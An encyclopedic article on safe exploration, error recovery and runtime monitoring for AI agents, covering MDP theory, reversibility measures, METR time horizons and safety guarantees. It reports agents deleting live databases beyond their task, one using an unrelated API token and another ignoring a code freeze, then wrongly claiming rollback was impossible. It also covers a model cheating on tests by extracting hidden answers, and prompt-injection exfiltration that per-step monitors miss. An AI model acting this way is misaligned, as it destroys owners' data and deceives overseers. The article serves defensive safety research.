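# Safe exploration, error recovery and runtime monitoring for AI agents

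## What are safe exploration, recovery and runtime monitoring?

Safe exploration, recovery and runtime monitoring are three ways to limit the damage an AI agent can do while it works. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. Safe exploration means learning what actions do without causing serious harm. Recovery means undoing or offsetting the agent's mistakes. Runtime monitoring means checking the agent's actions while it runs, usually with some power to stop them.

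An agent's wrong action takes effect immediately, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does nothing until a person acts on it. Some of these effects are permanent, or nearly so. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists payments, sent messages and deleted data among an agent's irreversible actions.

### One agent and one database

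Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent consists of a language model and software that gives it access to a terminal and the company's customer database. The model can act only through tool calls, each of which is one action on the outside world, such as a shell command or a database query. The model writes a call, the software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model reads the output before writing the next call. This loop of acting and observing continues until the agent finishes or someone stops it.

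Suppose the agent lists the tables, then searches for customers with the same email address and finds 4,000 records. It assumes they are duplicates and writes a command that deletes all but the oldest record at each address. The command is a mistake because several hundred of the records belong to couples and family firms who share an address, and the database has a "cascade" setting that deletes a customer's orders along with the customer. The agent hasn't checked for either problem.

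Safe exploration happens before the agent runs the command. The agent could try the deletion on a copy of the database, or ask the employee whether two customers may share an address. Either would expose the error before it damaged the real database. A runtime monitor would sit between the model and the database while the agent works. It could block any command that would delete more than 100 customers, or abort the deletion when orders begin to disappear. Recovery happens after the command has run. If the database has not yet made the change final, it can cancel the whole operation. Otherwise, restoring last night's backup will bring back the deleted records, but not this morning's orders, and it won't undo any emails the agent has since sent to customers.

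These categories overlap. A monitor that refuses a command acts before the command takes effect, and a trial on a copy is also an action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents built on large language models (LLMs), uses a similar division, sorting checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. Partnership on AI argues that no single control catches every failure, so it recommends controls at several points in the workflow.

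### Describing a run precisely

The *state* is everything about the agent's situation that affects what can happen next. Here it includes the contents of the database, the cascade setting, the backups, the agent's permissions and the text the model has read so far. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which sets the probability of each possible tool call given what the agent has seen. (This does not mean a company's safety rules.) A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which the agent acts.

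Most of the mathematics in this field starts from a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, usually a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. At step t, the policy picks an action aₜ and the next state is drawn from P. This repeats until the horizon.

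To define safety, we mark certain states as disasters, such as every state in which customer orders are lost and no copy exists. A run is safe if its trace never enters such a state. A run can finish its task and still be unsafe, for example if it removes all duplicates from the customer table but permanently loses the orders.

The model is an idealisation. The agent sees only the output of its queries, not the full state, so two different situations can look identical to it. Nobody has the table P for a real company's computers, either. The agent in the example went wrong because it was mistaken about P and acted as if deleting a customer would leave the orders alone.

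The three protections come from different fields. Safe exploration comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial, error and reward. These agents learn partly by making mistakes, which is a problem when the agent is a robot that could fall down a staircase. Recovery comes from research on databases and fault tolerance, where engineers assumed that machines would crash halfway through an operation and devised logs, transactions and checkpoints to get back to a sound state. Runtime monitoring comes from program verification, which tries to prove that a program meets a *specification*, a requirement written precisely enough for a program to check. Even when engineers can't prove this for every possible run, they can often check the run in progress. The methods also rely on assumptions from those fields. Database recovery works only for changes that pass through the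 database, and runtime monitoring depends on a correct specification, since a monitor will enforce a wrong one too.

### Why length matters

Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, and suppose the steps are independent, meaning that what happens at one has no bearing on the chance at another. The agent gets through n steps unharmed with probability 0.999ⁿ. More generally, if p is the risk per step, the chance of at least one disaster is

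1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Keeping it to 1% over the same run requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which is a hundred times lower.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one disaster at 0.1% per step | Risk per step that keeps the total near 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
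| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Real failures tend to cluster, though. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will carry the mistake into every later command. If 10% of tasks contain a trap like this and carry a 1% risk at every step, while the other 90% carry no risk, the average risk per step is still 0.1%, but the chance of disaster in a run of 1,000 steps is about 10%. In the extreme case, where one run in 1,000 fails at every step and the rest are safe, the chance falls to 0.1%. When failures cluster, the independent calculation therefore overestimates how many runs go wrong, although those that do may go wrong many times.

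METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides some evidence of clustering. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, far more of the tasks would show mixed results. These were failures to complete a task rather than disasters, so they only suggest that disasters may cluster too.

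One bound holds however the failures hang together. The chance of at least one disaster is never more than the sum of the risks at the individual steps:

P(at least one disaster) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

or n × p when all the risks are equal. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds because adding up the risks counts a run with two disasters twice, so the sum can overstate the total but cannot understate it. At 1 in 100,000 per step, 1,000 steps give at most 1%, with no assumption of independence. At 0.1% per step the bound is 100%, which is correct and useless.

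The bound is only as accurate as the figures that go into it. Each p is an average over the runs the agent will face, so an estimate from ordinary tasks is a poor guide to a week when someone is trying to trick it. The combined protection from a trial run, a monitor and a backup may also be less than the sum of its parts, because one misunderstanding could defeat all three.

### How long agents work today

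The usual evidence here is METR's "time horizon", which differs from the horizon defined above. METR measures how long human experts take on each task, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, and METR states that it is not the length of time an agent can act by itself. METR also notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

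METR's newest measurements date from 20 November 2026 and appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds tasks far longer than the earlier ones and some that require judgement, on which the models did worse than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no error margin, so "about a week" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

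The earlier figures show how wide such margins can be. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The suite had too few hard tasks for this, with five of the 228 being 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

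METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the runs in which it cheated, and METR endorses neither figure.

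The results also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for an AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

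On everyday work the numbers are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents independently completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The figures for March were 23% and 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the horizon at 80% success to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after he adjusts the figure in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes for Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of fast progress, but the horizon does depend on the required success rate, and safety requires a high one. METR does not report even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

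Figures for how long agents run in clock time are harder to find. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that its Claude model could work alone for more than 30 hours. This is a company's claim about its own product. An agent that made one tool call every two minutes would make 900 calls in 30 hours, close to the 1,000 steps in the calculation above.

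These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. A failed task may hurt nobody, and an agent can complete a task after wrecking something that the scoring program doesn't check. Mistakes also have milder consequences in METR's tasks than in real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones, which includes "unpunishing". A long time horizon shows that an agent can do long tasks, but not how often it would do something irreversible along the way.

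### Guarantees and test scores

Testing can only partly settle that question. Suppose the database agent completes 300 trial runs without a disaster. If its true rate of disaster were 1% per run, the chance of this happening would be only about 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs. These calculations also assume that the runs were independent and that future tasks will resemble the trial ones, which is doubtful for an agent that encounters new databases, new instructions and sometimes an attacker.

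A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement that a property holds, always or with a stated probability, if listed assumptions hold. In the notation of Dantas and colleagues, a plan π is a finite sequence of actions, and a safety property φ is a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing order in time, such as "authentication comes before data access". π ⊨ φ means that the plan's trace satisfies the property. Under an absolute guarantee, this is true of every plan the agent could carry out. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance of a violation is at most some number δ, and the guarantee has to specify what that probability is taken over. If δ is an average over all tasks, the agent may violate the property every time it does one rare kind of task and still meet the guarantee.

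Absolute guarantees often come from simple engineering. If an agent has a read-only database account, it cannot change the database through that account, even if the model is badly confused or under an attacker's control. We can prove this without estimating how the model will behave, but the proof assumes that the database enforces permissions correctly, and it covers only that account.

A small change to the example shows why the wording of a rule matters. Suppose the agent may delete customers but has no right to delete orders. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, deleting a customer still removes that customer's orders, because the cascade does not depend on the agent's rights over the orders table. The orders are lost even though the rule "the agent issues no delete command against orders" holds in every trace.

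A test score includes usefulness, which a safety proof can leave out. An agent that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, so Dantas and colleagues judge protections by the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while also satisfying φ.

A systematic search in May 2026 found 38 studies of how to specify, verify or enforce safety for LLM agents. None offered a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing safety, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. Checking each step separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. For example, a database agent might have permission to export the customer table to a folder and to share that folder with an outside contractor. A monitor that checks each command alone will approve both, allowing the agent to send customer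 data outside the company.

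## What makes an agent's mistake irreversible?

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

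The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API. These included `volumeDelete`, which took effect immediately without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its backups. Railway's *Backups* page lists as a known caveat that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

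Railway disputes Crane's account of the token. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the setup process did not make this option obvious. Crane maintains that every token had full permissions. Both agree that the volume was deleted without delay. If someone had deleted it through Railway's website, Crane would have had 48 hours to cancel.

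Later reports establish that PocketOS got its data back, although Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the most recent months. Techzine's account matches Crane's first post, written some 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway could not yet tell him whether anything better existed. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery. Crane had just called in lawyers, so he had little reason to cover for Railway. The chief executive's team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, but more than a day after Crane first alerted him in a public post on X, made within ten minutes of the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes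 the recovery as "apparently in full". It did not undo the disruption on the Saturday when, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts, rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the reply as a confession. In it, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had deleted the volume because it guessed that this would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but the reply is weak evidence for it. A language model generates an explanation of its conduct from the conversation so far, as it does any other text, and this conversation already contained the rules, the deletion and a demand for an explanation. Railway has confirmed the command and the token, but nobody can confirm the agent's reasoning in the same way.

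### Two similar deletions

An agent can be wrong about whether its mistake can be undone. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY (2025).

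Grigorev, the person responsible in the other case, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* how Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed his online course platform on 26 February 2026. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and keeps a file listing everything it manages. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started to build duplicates of things that already existed. Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates and copied the old file across while it worked. The agent put the old file, which listed the real platform, in place. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the file, including in this case two and a half years of students' work.

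The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself. The agent had announced the command beforehand, and he let it run because it sounded logical.

In all three cases, the agent had permission to delete live data while working on something its user thought of as separate: a staging environment, a development version, or a set of duplicates. Each owner believed for a while that the data was gone for good, but a copy then turned up. Ordinary backups didn't help PocketOS or Grigorev because a single command could delete them along with the data. All three deletions made the news, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data or how often owners recover it.

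### Reachability and traps

The formal study of irreversibility starts from reachability. In an MDP, a state y is reachable from a state x if some policy takes the agent from x to y with nonzero probability. An action in x is irreversible if it can lead to a state from which x is no longer reachable. Under this definition, an action can count as reversible even if the procedure for undoing it works only once in a thousand attempts. A stricter definition counts an action as reversible only if some policy returns the agent to x with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%.

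In a *communicating* MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. If the number of states is finite, it can do so in a finite number of steps on average, so it can try every action and still recover. Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that the MDP is communicating.

An MDP that is not communicating contains at least one trap, a set of states that no policy can leave. A trap need not be harmful. For example, an agent may be unable to undo the delivery of a parcel to the right address. But an agent that learns by trying everything will eventually enter the harmful traps, so some methods restrict it to states from which it can return.

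A database, for example, might have three states: intact, deleted with a backup remaining, and lost. The agent can delete the data, restore it while the backup exists, or delete the backup once the data is gone. It can move between the first two states in either direction, but the lost state is a trap because no action leads out of it.

### Relative reachability as a measure of side effects

A yes-or-no definition treats a restore that takes a minute and one that takes a month alike. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues replaced it with a number in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Let N be the number of steps that the agent needs to get from x to y, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The reachability of y from x is

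R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where E is the average over chance, and γᴺ counts as zero if the agent never arrives. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, and an unreachable state scores 0. As γ approaches 1, the number of steps stops mattering and R approaches the best achievable probability of ever reaching y.

To measure a side effect, Krakovna and colleagues compare the state s after the agent's action with a baseline b, the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at that step. They add up the reachability lost across all states:

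d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y and |S| is the number of states. The agent's reward falls by β × d, with β setting how much side effects matter against the task.

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the baseline is the intact database. Deleting the data while a backup exists lowers the reachability of the intact state from 1 to 0.9 and makes the other two states no harder to reach, so d = 0.1/3, or about 0.03. In the lost state, the reachability of the intact state has fallen from 1 to 0 and that of the deleted state from 0.9 to 0, so d = 1.9/3, or about 0.63, which is nineteen times as large. If γ were 1, deletion with a backup would carry no penalty.

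A penalty based only on whether the agent can still return to its starting state has two problems. It stops growing after the first irreversible act, because the starting state is already out of reach, so an agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred more without further penalty. It also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from making permanent changes, such as signing a contract. A baseline of inaction avoids the second problem, since those changes would have happened even if the agent had done nothing.

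The formula also requires a list of every state, but a company's computers have far too many states to list, and the transition probabilities are unknown. Its simple average weights all states equally, so losing access to a valuable state counts no more than losing access to a useless one.

### Reverse plans

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, treats reversibility as a property of an action across many states at once. In its simplest language, STRIPS, a state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a has preconditions, a set of facts that it adds and a set that it deletes, so the state after the action is

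a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) calls an action a *uniformly reversible* over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of actions π, called a reverse plan, undoes it from every state in S where a is possible. For each such state s, π must be possible after a and must lead back to s, so that π[a[s]] = s. S can contain every conceivable state, only those reachable in a given task, or only those that satisfy some condition.

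Whether an action is uniformly reversible can depend on which starting states S contains. Suppose an agent gives Ana access to a folder. If she had none before, revoking it undoes the action. If she already had access, the grant changed nothing, and revoking it would remove her earlier access. Both cases end in the same state, so no fixed plan can be right for both. If S contains only states in which Ana lacks access, the action is uniformly reversible. If S also contains states in which she has access, the agent needs a record of the earlier state to know which plan to use.

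Reverse plans are also hard to compute. Even when their length is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem, deciding whether an action has a reverse plan that works in all states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### What the definitions leave out

A reverse plan consists of actions, but the definition doesn't specify whose actions count. PocketOS couldn't restore its deleted volume, but Railway's staff could. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked Railway for help. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The outcomes may have differed because of Crane's founder-to-founder contact and 6.8 million views, or because of a technical difference between the volumes. Either way, an engineer who had asked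 in advance whether `volumeDelete` was reversible would have received the wrong answer for PocketOS.

A mistake can also become irreversible over time. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, so an error that nobody notices for three months may have no backup left from before it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced that it would delay all deletions by 48 hours. In June, however, a support reply in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) still described deletions through the command line and the API as immediate and permanent. An MDP can represent a deadline if its state includes the time, but then every action is strictly irreversible, because no action can restore the earlier time. Someone therefore has to choose which parts of the state the agent must restore.

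Disclosure raises a similar problem, because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. Under the definitions, sending the message correctly counts as irreversible if the model's state includes what the readers know, since no action restores their ignorance, but it appears reversible if the state includes only the database.

Undoing a mistake can also destroy work that other people have done since, because the condition π[a[s]] = s requires a return to the exact earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and then one of three methods was used to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight such trials. A cautious rule, which restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, preserved that work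 but did not complete the repair. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's in the four trials where they had changed different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the merge left the conflict for someone to resolve.

The tests with Git, the standard system for recording versions of code, found two problems with its usual command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes). The command removes the latest commit, so if a colleague has committed something after the agent, it removes the colleague's commit from the history and keeps the agent's. It also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. The command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

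In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and a second writer added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database exactly to its original state, but also deleted the second writer's row. A command that updated existing data had already committed its change by the time it returned, so a rollback could not undo it. The researchers could restore the old values if they had saved them, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, the repair stopped without changing anything.

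The trials, 32 with Git and SQLite and 48 with files, all used invented data. The second writer always acted after the agent had finished and before the repair began, so the trials don't show what happens when someone writes during a repair. They do show that an action with a known undo command isn't always reversible.

### Five levels of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose giving an agent's software a label, before each tool call, for how far the call's effects could be undone. An action counts as exactly restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the person or system for whom the agent acts can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They applied the label to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

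| Level | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
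| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or damage that nobody can repair or compensate | Never act without authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

More than half of the tools that change anything are at R4. Some tools get a lower level when their arguments match a narrowly defined harmless form, and a call the software does not recognise counts as R4. A company can also lower a level by saving the earlier state first, as long as the software receives confirmation of the copy before the call goes ahead. A company cannot lower the level of a disclosure.

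The label for a `volumeDelete` command depends on the circumstances. Judged by the support reply of April 2026, the deletion was R4, but PocketOS got its data back through Railway's staff, which makes it R3. The same deletion made through the website can be cancelled for 48 hours, so it is close to R1 until that deadline passes.

The levels in the table are draft judgements, made with AI assistance, and a review casts doubt on many of them. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The disagreement was greatest for the tools that the draft called restorable, which matter most when deciding whether to let an agent act alone. He left one of these 31 tools at R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher level. Many differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could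 reverse it.

The review does not establish which ratings are right. Sufi was the only reviewer, and for 139 of the ratings he approved an AI's suggestions in batches. He also reviewed a larger share of the rare levels, so the 51% match does not estimate accuracy across all 536 tools. All 738 checks in a separate set passed, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the rules they were checking. The passing checks therefore show only that the software follows the rules, which may be wrong.

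### Labels that tools already carry

MCP lets toolmakers attach hints that can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with things outside a closed system. The standard warns against trusting these hints unless their source is trusted. The hints don't cover whether a tool's action can be undone, who may undo it, what resources that would take or how long it remains possible.

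Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own levels and could compare 481 tools. The two labels differed for 118. For 61, the difference changed whether the agent would need a person's approval first. Of these, 41 would need it only under the hints and 20 only under the draft levels. Ten tools that the draft calls irreversible carried a read-only hint. Because the draft levels are unreliable, these figures are counts of disagreements, not of errors in the hints. Regardless of how anyone labels the tools, no combination of hints translates to R2, so an action that someone can offset at a known cost looks either safer or more dangerous than it is.

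### Replaying recorded attacks

To see what the levels would change in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained planted hostile instructions. They compared a simple rule that requires asking a person before any action that writes data with a *session guard* that also tracks what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

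The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action that carried it out in 29 of them. The session guard would have paused all 29 actions, while the simple rule would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

All 11 additional catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a way to leak data. The concern is reasonable, since an agent can put stolen information into the web address it requests. But when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught the same 18 attacks as the simple rule. The result of 29 out of 29 also excludes another 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not trace to an action, so it is not a detection rate for attacks in general.

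Both rules often trigger a request for a person's answer. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally completed its task, the guard would have interrupted 651 at least once. Its value therefore depends on how carefully people answer, which the replay cannot measure. The recordings all come from one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also continue after each imagined pause, whereas a real agent might have stopped or looked for another way to do the same thing.

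## Can an agent explore without entering harmful states?

An agent in an unfamiliar system has to try some actions to find out what they do, and a trial may be a mistake it can't undo. Whether it can learn safely depends on what it knows before the first trial.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose an agent has two actions that nobody has tried. One leads to a state that always gives a high reward, the other to a state that always gives a low reward, and the agent can't leave either state. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Hutter used an example with almost the same name in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

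No learning method can guarantee a good result here. Two worlds can differ only in which action leads to the good state and which leads to the bad one. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until it has acted, so it picks the first action with the same probability q in both. It reaches the good state with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, and the smaller of these is at most one half. If the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0, then in at least one of the worlds the agent's expected shortfall against the best policy, called its *regret*, is at least T/2 over T steps.

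A third action, "do nothing", would let the agent avoid hell for certain, but it would then never find heaven either.

One response is to score the agent differently. Hutter considers counting the wrong first choice as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, and calls this fairer "in a sense". Plaut and colleagues object that if an agent is judged only on whether it does the best it can from its current state, an agent that has entered hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally good.

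Agents that meet this forgiving standard in the long run are *asymptotically optimal*, and they can be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in a world without a "heaven" of maximal reward forever, such an agent will eventually cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose regular access to it. If the agent permanently stopped trying something, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more try leads to heaven.

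Every guarantee of safe exploration therefore depends on an assumption about the world. Some researchers remove the problem by assuming a communicating MDP or periodic resets. Others let the agent ask a mentor, which the next section covers. The methods below give the agent some knowledge in advance and differ mainly in what knowledge they require.

### A limit on average cost

The usual way to add safety to reinforcement learning is a *constrained MDP*. Besides the reward r, each step has a cost c, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

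maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over chance, the sums run over one episode and d is the cost budget. A delivery robot might earn reward for approaching its destination and incur a cost of 1 for each collision.

The budget limits the average cost per run. With d = 1, a robot that has no collisions in 19 runs and 20 in the twentieth is exactly on budget. If a disaster costs 1 and can happen only once per run, the expected cost equals the probability of disaster, so d = 0.01 allows a disaster in one run out of 100. An agent could respect that limit in each of 10,000 training runs and still cause about 100 disasters. Setting d = 0 would rule out disasters, since costs are never negative, but if every policy carries some small risk, no policy meets the limit.

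Many algorithms don't keep to the limit during training. They learn an action's cost by taking it, then adjust the policy until its cost is within the limit. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, note that most guarantees for constrained MDPs hold only once learning has converged, or only in expectation. Such guarantees are of little use when a single violation can wreck the machine.

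### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, restrict the agent to policies that leave it a way home. The agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. It follows an outbound policy until a recall at some random time, then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe if some return policy satisfies

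P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ the chosen safety level.

The probability accounts for the recall time, chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world. For a helicopter learning to fly, a level of 98% means it has a 98% chance of being able to land safely when it is recalled.

A single return policy has to work in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent enters a room with two doors. It knows that one leads home and the other locks behind it, but not which is which. A way home exists in either world, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.

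This requirement makes the exact problem NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel show this using 3SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause gives three variables a required value and is satisfied if at least one of them has it. They build a route home with one stage per clause and three passages per stage. Each passage is open only if its variable has the required value. The agent's belief gives every assignment equal weight, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment opens at least one passage at every stage. A fast way to decide whether a safe policy exists would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

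An agent that takes the shortcut of averaging all the possible worlds into one can underestimate its risk of getting stuck. Suppose it can step down a ledge and believes there is an 80% chance that the ledge is low enough to climb back up. The climb will either work every time or never, so the agent has a 20% chance of being stuck for good. But in the averaged world each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so an agent that keeps trying always gets home.

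Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged world but subtract a penalty for every step whose outcome the agent is unsure about. For the ledge, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4, and the calculation gives a 60% chance of return when the true chance is 80%. They prove that this estimate never exceeds the true chance, so any policy that passes the corrected test is safe. A computer can find such a policy by solving two standard problems, first for the best return policy and then for the best outbound policy.

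However, the agent rejects some safe policies. If the required chance of return is 70%, it would refuse to step down the ledge even though its true chance is 80%. It may also miss places it could have explored safely.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps and measured how much uncertainty about the terrain's height it removed. Their method still did far better than exploring without caution.

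| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed (reduction in entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that averaged the worlds without the penalty did equally badly, even with a nominal requirement of 98%. Safe exploration was impossible when the requirement was 100%.

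An agent can also learn a return policy by practice instead of computing one from a belief. A robot might alternate between a policy for the task and a *learned reset policy*, which earns reward for getting back to the start. It would turn back when its estimated chance of return fell too low. This method doesn't require a list of possible worlds. But the robot most needs the estimate in unfamiliar places, where it is least reliable because it comes from returns the robot has already attempted.

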